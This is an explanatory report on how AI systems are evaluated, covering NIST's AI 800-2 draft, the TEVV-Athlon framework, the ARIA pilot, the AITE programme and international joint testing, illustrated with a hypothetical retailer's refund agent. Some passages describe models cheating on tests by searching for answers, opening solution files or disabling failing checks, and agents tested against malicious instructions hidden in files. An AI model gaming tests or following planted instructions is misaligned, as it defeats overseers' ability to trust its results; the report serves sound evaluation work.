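The evaluator should also measure the parts of a construct separately. To resist a false claim, the agent has to notice that the claim conflicts with the records, and then keep refusing when the customer argues. The firm writes 200 false claims in which the customer accepts the first answer and 200 in which the customer keeps pushing. If the agent pays 4 claims in the first group and 36 in the second, the combined rate is 10%, but the separate rates are 2% and 18%. The retailer then knows to work on how the agent handles pressure, since better access to the records would make little difference.

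The firm also has to choose a metric that fits the business. The Network gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may care most about missing no strong candidate (recall) and another about letting no weak one through (precision). Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the agent rejects 60, of which 40 are false. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. It has let 10 false claims through and rejected 20 honest ones. A stricter agent would probably let fewer false claims through but reject more honest ones, so the firm should report both numbers and let the retailer decide what it can accept.

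Then the firm explains why its tasks represent the construct, compares its test with existing ones and finds a baseline. For the baseline, it could give the same 400 claims to experienced clerks. If the clerks wrongly pay 15% of the claims with a persistent customer, the agent's 18% looks much less alarming than if they wrongly paid 1%.

After settling the construct, the firm looks for a suitable public benchmark. τ-bench is an obvious candidate. The Network advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where they can, which would be worthwhile for τ-bench because the Princeton researchers found that grading errors had distorted some of their measurements. The firm also checks whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes them, and whether it has enough varied items. To show with 95% confidence that an agent pays fewer than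 2% of false claims, the firm must test it on at least 149 false claims, even if the agent pays none of them.

Another concern is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test material. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions or answers private. NIST's AITE programme has begun to take a similar approach by testing models on data they were not trained on, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

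The firm would probably conclude that τ-bench is related to the retailer's question but doesn't answer it, because the benchmark has different policies and customers. It would then have to write its own claims, but the Network's guidance doesn't cover building new evaluations. The guidance also excludes agents, propensity and attempts to break a system's safeguards, although the Network says many of its practices apply to agents too. Yet the main worry here is how the refund agent behaves when people try to cheat it. The questions in the guidance helped the firm define its test, but the Network wrote them for a simpler kind of evaluation, in which a model answers and a machine grades the answer.

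### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST took a broader approach in August 2026 with the draft of AI 200-2, which is meant to suit almost any AI system, including agents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build a custom assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from several parts. An organisation tests a system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. To learn about wrong payments, for instance, the retailer could combine a scripted set of claims, an afternoon in which staff try to trick the agent, and a survey of the clerks who work beside it. If the agent does well on the script but badly against the staff, the retailer has a reason to distrust the script.

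*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists four stages in the method: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The first two turn a risk into a test. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them, then decides what to measure and how. In the last stage, it interprets the results for the decision-maker. For the retailer, that means saying whether the evidence supports removing the clerks, which may be a different question from whether the agent met its target score.

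Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. NIST applies this to developers who optimise a system for a benchmark. A developer who knew the retailer's 400 claims could train the agent to reject them without making it any harder to fool with new ones. NIST recommends using several complementary methods and testing in real-world conditions. This makes gaming harder, though a developer with enough notice could presumably prepare for a familiar set of tests too.

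Marks considers the draft's flexibility part of its value. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk, and a universal list of tests would encourage this. Before relying on an evaluation, he would want to know what it left untested. This is a good argument for flexibility when a shop is assessing its own agent, but it is less helpful to a buyer comparing two vendors that each designed their own TEVV-Athlon, because their results would be no easier to compare than those of the electronics shop and the clothing shop.

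### ARIA and the use of human testers

NIST has also tried its own design in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which human testers talk to the system and trained annotators judge the conversations afterwards. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*. NIST tested them in three scenarios: giving information about a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning trips.

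Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave the application a short, fixed list of prompts. The meal planner's list had eight, including requests for a hamburger recipe for someone with coeliac disease and for a meal that was as raw as possible. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip they might actually take. An application could break a rule by releasing something it should have withheld or by withholding something harmless, so one that refused every question about television would not have passed.

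Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers in a tree, the Contextual Robustness Index, with individual questions at the bottom and one score at the top. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
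|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task, but the worst score in each row came from a different level of testing. Red teaming exposed the most problems in the trip planner, field testing with ordinary users in the television guide, and the fixed prompts in the meal planner. Using only the fixed prompts would have given the trip planner a nearly perfect 0.72, and using only field testing would have missed most of the meal planner's problems. This is decent evidence for testing in more than one way, although three examples can't show how often it matters.

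The single score also depends on how the evaluator combines the levels. In all three examples, the overall score is the worst of the three level scores. Averaging them would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to about 4.2 without any change in its behaviour. Taking the worst makes sense for someone looking for hazards, but a company that wanted a better-looking number could use the average and still honestly call it a robustness score. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division behind the programme, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" for systems this complex, though the tree does let a reader see the scores behind that number.

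The pilot is weaker on construct validity. NIST used harmless topics as stand-ins for serious ones, which let members of the public take part safely. Television spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and dietary requests stood in for harmful bias in personalised answers. But developers train models specifically to withhold weapons instructions and rarely train them to withhold spoilers, so a model that reveals spoilers may still withhold weapons instructions. The reverse is also possible. Evidence that applications leaking spoilers also leak more serious secrets would greatly strengthen the case for using spoilers as a stand-in.

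Contrary to its own guidance, NIST also matched the annotation questions and questionnaire items to the construct only after the testing, in an exercise it calls a crosswalk. An evaluator who works this way is limited to what the questions happened to capture, and has more freedom to pick the ones that give a convenient answer. NIST plans to do the matching while it designs the questions in future. In September 2026, it followed the pilot with an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* for others who want to run similar evaluations (listed on NIST's *Search Publications by* page).

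Human judgement took a lot of labour and was not always decisive. In 741 cases, annotators had to judge whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and could not decide in the other 111, about one in seven. A smaller set of annotations that NIST labels "calibrated" contains 49 violations in 267 judgements, or 18%, compared with 29% of the definite answers in the first, uncalibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that calibration made the annotators more lenient. But it is large enough that anyone quoting a violation rate from ARIA should say which set it comes from.

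Experts and users sometimes disagreed as well. In field testing of the meal planner, annotators' judgements gave a risk score of 3.56, while users' answers gave 2.03. For the television guide, users' answers gave the higher score, at 5.00 against 3.58. One possible reason is that a viewer notices a spoiler immediately, while a person with a food allergy may not recognise every ingredient that contains the allergen. A retailer that relied on customer satisfaction to find wrong refunds would have a similar problem, because a customer who cheated the agent would be satisfied with the result.

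### Evidence on construct validity

Much of the guidance tells evaluators to start from existing benchmarks, so the quality of those benchmarks limits what the guidance can achieve. The broadest evidence on their quality comes from *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a systematic review presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that patterns in what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, which tasks they used and how they scored answers undermined the conclusions people drew from the results. The reviewers noted that strong construct validity is especially important for abstract qualities such as safety and robustness, which also appear in MEASURE 2.

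The review covers published research, so it does not directly show how good companies' private tests are. A shop that writes its own refund claims knows its business better than an academic who writes a general test of reasoning. But conference reviewers have at least looked at a published benchmark, while nobody outside the shop may have looked at its claims.

Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work at NIST, reach a similar judgement in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning based on accuracy at answering mathematics problems, which has the same weakness as judging a model by its bar exam results.

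Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its connections to the measures that should reflect it and the outcomes it should predict. *Validity*, a chapter from Stanford's AIMS lab, applies this idea to AI evaluation. If the retailer's test measures resistance to false claims, agents that do better on it should lose less money to false claims in use, and a second test of that resistance should rank them in roughly the same order. If neither happens, the test is measuring something else.

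This check takes time and data from live use, which a team may not have before launch. Keller and colleagues still list as an open question how well evaluations before deployment predict what happens afterwards. An evaluator following the guidance can therefore give reasons for linking a test to a risk, but will often have no outcome data to confirm the link.

### The pull toward what a machine can score

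A team running thousands of conversations can't easily pay people to read them all, so it uses software to grade them. The Network concedes that this can create "selection pressure" toward constructs that software can easily score, leading evaluators to favour proxies over what they wanted to know.

In the retailer's case, the original aim might be that the agent treats customers fairly. A program can quickly compare the refund in the database with the correct amount, but it can't so easily tell whether the agent misled a customer about their rights or made an honest person argue for half an hour before paying. The team automates the comparison because it is easy and reports the result as "fairness". The score rises every quarter and nobody has lied, but after a few rounds of improvement the agent pays the right sums and treats people badly.

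The Network proposes that evaluators decide whether to automate grading as a separate design step, and consider whether automation would distort what the test measures. If they automate, it recommends comparing the automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using automated tests for screening or as a baseline, with periodic human review.

Comparing the software's scores with human judgements, like correcting for scoring errors under MEASURE 2.13, is much more likely to reveal that the software misapplied the scoring rule than that the rule itself is bad. If the retailer asks both the software and its staff whether the agent paid the correct amount, they may agree in 99% of cases and still overlook every customer who gave up before getting an answer. Human reviewers help with this only if someone gives them the whole conversation and asks the original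 question of whether the agent treated the customer fairly. ARIA suggests that even then some reviewers will be unable to decide.

Language models have eased the problem, which was worse when software could grade little more than multiple-choice answers. The model that the Princeton researchers used to check transcripts also quoted evidence of each violation and rated how serious it was. A retailer could instruct a similar grader to look for misleading statements as well. The grader's instructions would then define a misleading statement, and the retailer would have to check that definition as carefully as an answer key.

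An evaluator can also leave a concept partly undefined. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator could break into small metrics for automated testing or ask users about in a survey. The survey keeps more of what people mean by satisfaction but tends to be slower, more expensive and less consistent. Breaking the concept into metrics may improve reliability but reduce validity. NIST adds that TEVV may never be able to fully assess some objectives, including contested ones about ethical behaviour.

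A similar preference affects which risks get good guidance. AI 800-2 and the Network's document both concentrate on automated tests because evaluators can run them cheaply and at scale, and the Network expects new evaluators to begin with them. NIST has started to fill one gap with its draft on uplift, which it says is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the EU code also lists evading human oversight and operating autonomously among the capabilities a developer should consider. Surveying ready-made, machine-graded question sets is an unpromising way to start testing for these, because a model can describe how to evade oversight in a multiple-choice answer without being able to do so, and can also evade oversight without ever having been asked about it.

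## Making test results repeatable

Suppose the outside firm runs its 400 false claims and finds that the refund agent pays 10% of them. A month later, the retailer's own staff run the same claims on the same model and get 16%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The staff may have set up the test differently, but unless both teams wrote down what they did, the retailer can't tell which figure to use. An unannounced update to the vendor's model between the two tests could produce the same gap.

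### What changes a score when the model stays the same

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of one, from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how readily it picks an unlikely candidate. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely one, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but in practice the answers still vary a little. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes some of this variation to how providers batch requests, which an evaluator usually can't control.

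The choice of provider can also affect test results. Two companies may offer the same model under the same name, but one may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, or accept shorter inputs. With a shorter input limit, a refund agent could lose the start of a long argument, including the delivery date that settles it.

The second part of NIST's AI 800-2 draft covers these problems. It begins with the protocol, the full set of procedures for an evaluation, from wording the prompts to scoring the answers. The Network refers people who evaluate agents to the draft for further choices, such as how to design the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps.

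An evaluator would like to treat two agents identically so that the comparison is fair, but has to adapt the prompt to each to find out the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The Network deals with this conflict by separating the production of answers from the grading. Every model should face the same scoring rule and grader, but how closely the prompts and settings should match depends on the purpose of the test.

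The table combines the advice in the two documents with examples from the refund agent.

| Source of variation | Possible effect on the refund agent | Advice to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | It refuses a false claim on one run and pays it on the next | Record and justify the settings; vary the run by repeating each item |
| Prompt format | "Keep the customer happy" leads to more payments than "follow the policy" | Fix it for a like-for-like comparison, or tune it to find the best performance; record every version |
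| Number of attempts | A fraudster with five tries succeeds more often than one with a single try | Fix a number that suits the purpose; record how the attempts combine into a score |
| Token budget and reasoning effort | It stops before it has checked the delivery record | Fix them to suit the purpose; report them with the score |
| Tools and scaffold | It can't see a customer's earlier refunds | Record them as part of the protocol |
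| Grader | The grader passes an agent that promised a refund but had not yet paid it | Fix it for all models; check a sample against human judgement |
| Provider | A cheaper copy of the model forgets the start of the conversation | Record it; investigate large differences from published scores |
| Software faults | The payment system crashes, so no false claim gets paid | Find them in small trial runs, repair them and rerun the affected items |

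A margin of error normally covers only some of these rows. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* from Princeton notes that NIST acknowledges in the draft that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can shift results at random or in one direction. If the firm ran all 400 claims with one set of instructions, its "10%, plus or minus 3" doesn't cover how the result might differ with another set. The draft's remedy is a sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator changes a setting and sees how much the score changes. The Princeton researchers think the draft understates the problem, because agents in their tests often coped with a broken connection but failed when a request was reworded.

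### Tuning, tracking and debugging

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score has probably chosen a prompt that was partly lucky on those items. The score will tend to fall when somebody else tries the prompt on new items. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap: two to five items for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

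Splitting the claims makes the final figure less precise. If the firm follows the percentages and keeps 100 of its 400 false claims for the final run, it will have fewer than the 149 it needs to show that the agent pays fewer than 2% of false claims. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. So the firm could keep 150 claims for the final run and tune on the other 250, or write more claims.

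Tracking how each test was run would have settled the dispute between 10% and 16%. The Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and all the settings. It also advises them to keep the full conversations and the grader's assessments, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. With such records from both teams, the retailer could list the claims on which their results differed and read what the agent did in each, which it couldn't do with summary scores alone.

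Debugging should begin on a few items before the full run and continue during it. Some faults are ordinary, such as a grader rejecting a correct answer because of its format. Others come from the model finding a shortcut, such as searching for the answers online, opening a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling a check that it is failing. The Network's precautions are to turn off internet access where the task doesn't need it, seal off the test environment, and have another model scan the transcripts for signs of cheating, with people checking a sample of what it flags.

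The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch a badly served model, but evaluators who look for bugs only when they disagree with the developer will mostly find the bugs that cause disagreement, and their scores will drift toward the developer's. Reading some transcripts from runs that went as expected would reduce this bias.

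### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

After settling the protocol and correcting the faults, the evaluator still has to decide how many times to run each item. That number depends on what the score is supposed to describe, which evaluators often leave unstated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on only the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all the items of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

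Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a model's mean accuracy is 0.70. The model finds some items easy and others hard, so its chance of success differs from item to item, with a variance of 0.12. It also doesn't give the same answer to an item every time, which adds an average variance of 0.09 within items. If $n$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of runs of each, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between items and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them, the standard errors are

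$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}}.$$

The first formula leaves out the variance between items because the 200 items are the whole subject of the measurement. Some are harder than others, but nobody is using them to estimate anything else. For generalized accuracy they are a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. In percentage points, the results are:

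| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.4 |

Five runs more than halve the standard error of benchmark accuracy but cut that of generalized accuracy by less than a fifth. More runs would make the result more repeatable, but even a million would not get the standard error of generalized accuracy below 2.4 points, because they would all use the same 200 items. If the evaluator instead spent the same 1,000 answers on 1,000 different items, one run each, the standard error of benchmark accuracy would still be 0.9 points and that of generalized accuracy would fall to 1.4. This is harder to do because somebody has to write and check another 800 items, whereas extra runs need only computing time.

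The choice can change which product a company buys. Suppose a second model scores 74% on the same items, also with five runs and the same variances. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.7 for generalized accuracy. The second model is clearly better on these 200 items, but may not be better on similar items. Comparing the models item by item would usually reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy, since a hard item tends to lower both scores. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, notes that some pairs of real models also differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

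The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$. With one run per item, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points here, which is right for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy. At least some items need a second run to show how the total variance of 0.21 divides into 0.12 and 0.09, because after a single run, an item the model always fails looks the same as one it failed only this time. NIST's AI 800-2 draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, partly because they also show how consistent an agent is.

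Keller and colleagues recommend going further and fitting a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple generic form, it is

$$y_{ijr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $y_{ijr}$ is 1 if AI model $j$ gets item $i$ right on run $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gets the item right. The ability of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, and the difficulty of item $i$ is $b_i$. The equation is "mixed" because the abilities are fixed, while the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A model with an ability of 1 gets an item of average difficulty right 73% of the time and an item with a difficulty of 2 right 27% of the time. Benchmark accuracy is the average of $p_{ij}$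 over the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its average over the whole distribution of difficulties.

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as, in the simple form above, that the relative difficulty of items is the same for every model. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a failed check may expose a fault in the benchmark.

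The item difficulties are also useful for choosing questions. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who picked questions labelled "expert" might therefore not get a harder test.

Splitting the variance can also distinguish tasks with the same average score. A group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that the models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. A developer could therefore look for the table questions its model gets wrong, but would learn more about the argument task from extra runs.

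Readers of a published result need to know whether its margin of error refers to accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or on similar tasks in general. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model that the British and American centres published in July, gives 95% confidence intervals for success on ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An interval that covers only the flaws in the benchmark would be narrower than one that covers flaws of that kind in general.

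"Of the same kind" also has a narrow meaning. If one employee wrote all 400 of the firm's false claims, generalized accuracy describes the agent's performance on other claims that employee might have written. It doesn't describe performance on claims written by a professional fraudster, even if the model fits well.

### The same tests in several countries

One team's margin of error doesn't include the differences between teams. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has studied these differences in a series of joint exercises, the first in November 2024. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second, which looked at whether results change with the language of the test. The third was on agents, and the Network released its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to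 the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Eight countries and the Commission took part. The United States did not, although its centre had built the version of one benchmark that the participants used.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of a joint exercise in testing AI models. The researchers wanted to learn about testing methods more than about the models, which they do not name. One strand covered cybersecurity, and the other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

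For cybersecurity, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. Forty puzzles came from Cybench and 79 from the easier Intercode. All three teams started from the same baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. Each team then changed different settings, one at a time.

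The choice of benchmark made by far the most difference. In Seah and colleagues' hierarchical statistical model of the results, temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for Model E. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by about 39%.

Model F was barely affected, probably because its other sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, which limited how much its output could vary at high temperatures. Model E's settings did not exclude them, so the comparison doesn't prove that F is more robust. A report that gave only the temperature would have left out this difference. Such details are also easy to get wrong. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their list of key findings, contrary to their own analysis.

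Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. E apparently spent the tokens repeating unproductive steps. Both models' gains had levelled off before 1 million tokens. The paper warns that a stronger model might make better use of a large budget, in which case a low limit would understate what it can do. These models solved only about a tenth of Cybench, so the warning is probably more relevant to the agents of late 2026 than the result is.

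Without the Python tool, the agents mostly ran Python through the command line instead, and their scores changed less than one might expect. But on Intercode, removing the tool raised Model E's token use about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. A retailer that pays by the token would pay much more, even if the score hardly changed.

The results for prompt wording are harder to interpret. Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to about 62% and 63% with two alternative prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning, but the statistical model showed no clear effect of prompts overall. With only two alternatives and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

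Repeated attempts were worthwhile. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39. A team that tried each puzzle only once would therefore get a different list of solved puzzles if it repeated the test. The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Software faults were the most awkward problem because some caused the same failure every time, which can look like a firm result. Both models failed all ten attempts at an Intercode puzzle that required downloading a file. The team checked by hand and found that the file was available in an ordinary web browser, so the fault was probably in the test's virtual machine. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A search for error messages found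 signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could have worked around many of these faults, so they don't account for every failure, but they may have made both models look less capable than they were.

The strand on fraud and leaks showed more disagreement about grading. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two other models, A and B, and the participating institutes judged the results in the languages they knew. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests that came with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or could be completed carelessly. Two more models, C and D, also graded the transcripts.

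Two automated graders, Model C and Model D, disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases respectively, depending on the language. Even 15% is about 23 of the 156 tasks. The graders were usually more lenient than people, which would tend to raise the overall pass rate. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, which the human annotators counted as a failure because the agent had already partly complied. For Mandarin Chinese, both graders were stricter than the humans, so an evaluator couldn't correct the scores by subtracting the same number of points for every language.

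The people didn't always agree with one another either. They differed over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and over when to mark a transcript as impossible to assess. Such differences may explain why the Canadian contributors give Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French contributors give it as 60%, although the two teams worked together on the same transcripts. If 89 of the 156 tasks passed, the rate is 57.1%, and leaving out eight tasks as impossible to assess would raise it to 60%.

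Translation also introduced faults. Model B passed about 8 percentage points more of the sensitive-information tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, partly because it often failed to use the translated tools. If so, fixing the tools or improving the model's Farsi would make the model look less safe.

The exercise is good evidence about which settings and judgements can change a score, but it is not a full test of reproducibility, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, once for each model and language, and the cybersecurity teams divided the settings among themselves. A stricter test would have several teams follow the same written protocol without talking to one another, then compare their scores. Singapore and South Korea have since worked on making the tasks more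 realistic. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports their joint test of whether agents protect sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

Another way to get comparable results is to have one organisation run the test for everybody and keep the questions secret. NIST began doing this in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). Developers submit their models, and NIST scores them on data held in a closed environment. NIST uses the same data, metric and scoring for every model, and developers cannot train on the test items, deliberately or by accident.

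NIST's (2026) road map for the programme also invites organisations to contribute data. A contributor supplies an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a meaningful task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. In principle, a group of retailers could submit a few thousand old refund claims with the correct decisions. They might wait some time, because NIST plans to take very few new tests in the first of its four phases and to choose early ones by how easy they are to add and their likely impact.

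The programme started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The evaluation period opened in August 2026. All three tasks involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. NIST's *FAQs* describe the material as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. None of the tasks tests an agent that uses tools or acts over many steps.

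Keeping test data secret prevents contamination but makes independent checking harder. Outside teams have to rely on NIST to rerun the test, inspect the items for mistakes like the misnamed "encrypt.txt", and judge whether they represent the task well. NIST plans a public leaderboard that gives the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each named model, which would let readers compare models without seeing the questions. But developers take part voluntarily, so a company that expects a poor score can stay off the leaderboard.

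## What is disclosed, and to whom

After the outside firm tests the refund agent, it gives the retailer a report, a spreadsheet of scores and the transcripts of 400 conversations. The retailer can keep all of this private, show part of it to an auditor or a regulator, or publish it. The retailer's staff need the details to repair the agent. A regulator needs enough to check that the retailer met its obligations, and can usually ask for more. Another retailer considering the same agent sees only what someone has chosen to publish.

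### Who sees the results under each framework

| Framework | The organisation's own files | An official or auditor | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Tests, metrics, results and risks left unmeasured | Nothing | Nothing compulsory |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of monitoring and risk assessment | The auditor inspects the evidence | The certificate, if the company shows it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including signed test reports | National authorities, on request | For most systems, an entry in an EU database with the instructions for use |
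| EU code for general-purpose models | Records, for at least ten years | The Commission's AI Office gets a full report on each model | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

NIST's framework mainly serves the organisation that uses it. In its introduction to MEASURE, NIST calls for measurement in "an open and transparent process", but none of the outcomes requires a company to publish anything, and no agency collects the documentation.

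NIST has since drafted templates for describing datasets and models to outsiders, and took comments on them until 16 September 2026. The templates should make such descriptions more consistent and easier to compare, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Using them is voluntary, and the draft uses "shall" only for what a document must contain for its publisher to claim conformity. If a vendor does claim conformity, a buyer could hold it to the full list of required contents.

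Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor can read the retailer's test reports but doesn't publish them. The standard's annex has controls on informing users and communicating incidents, but the retailer largely decides what users need to know. A customer who asks for proof will normally get only the certificate.

Under the EU code, developers disclose far more to officials than to the public. A developer of a model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report contains all the evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests and brought out the model's best performance. It also includes any reports from external evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

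Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like but not to find rare faults. If the model cheated in 2% of its runs, five random transcripts would include a case of cheating only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but their usefulness depends largely on whether it has the staff to read them.

The code requires developers to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Developers may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A reader of the summary may learn that a model stayed below the developer's unacceptable tier without getting the data needed to check that result.

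### The reporting practices in NIST AI 800-2

The third part of NIST's AI 800-2 draft covers what evaluators should tell their readers. Smith reports that NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, NIST also asks evaluators to share details of the evaluation and to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

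Item-level results, which show how a system did on each task, can settle some comparisons that totals cannot. Suppose one agent pays 40 of the firm's 400 false claims and a rival pays 28. If the buyer has only the totals, the difference is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, which could be due to chance. But the claim-by-claim results might show that the first agent paid the same 28 claims as the rival, plus 12 more. If the agents were equally good, all 12 disagreements would favor the same agent only about once in 2,000 tests. If the agents had paid entirely different claims, the evidence of a real difference would still be weak.

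NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how NIST's centre has used AI tools to search transcripts for agents that cheated on a test. The Princeton researchers, who found wrong refunds by checking transcripts, want NIST to describe releasing transcripts as necessary for judging an agent's safety, as well as helpful for reproducing results. However, released transcripts can expose customers' details, secret test items or instructions for breaking a system's safeguards.

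To qualify its claims, the firm would have to write something like "the agent paid 10% of 400 false claims, all in English and all written by one employee". "The agent is 90% resistant to fraud" is shorter, but few readers would guess how narrow the test was. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to state whether a person will check the agent's work. In their view, 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a clerk but too low for one that works alone.

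### What an outsider needs to rerun a test

Another team that wanted to repeat the firm's test would need:

- the 400 claims, the correct decision for each, and the script for customers who argue
- the firm's full record of its protocol, including the exact versions of the agent, the model inside it and any model that did the grading
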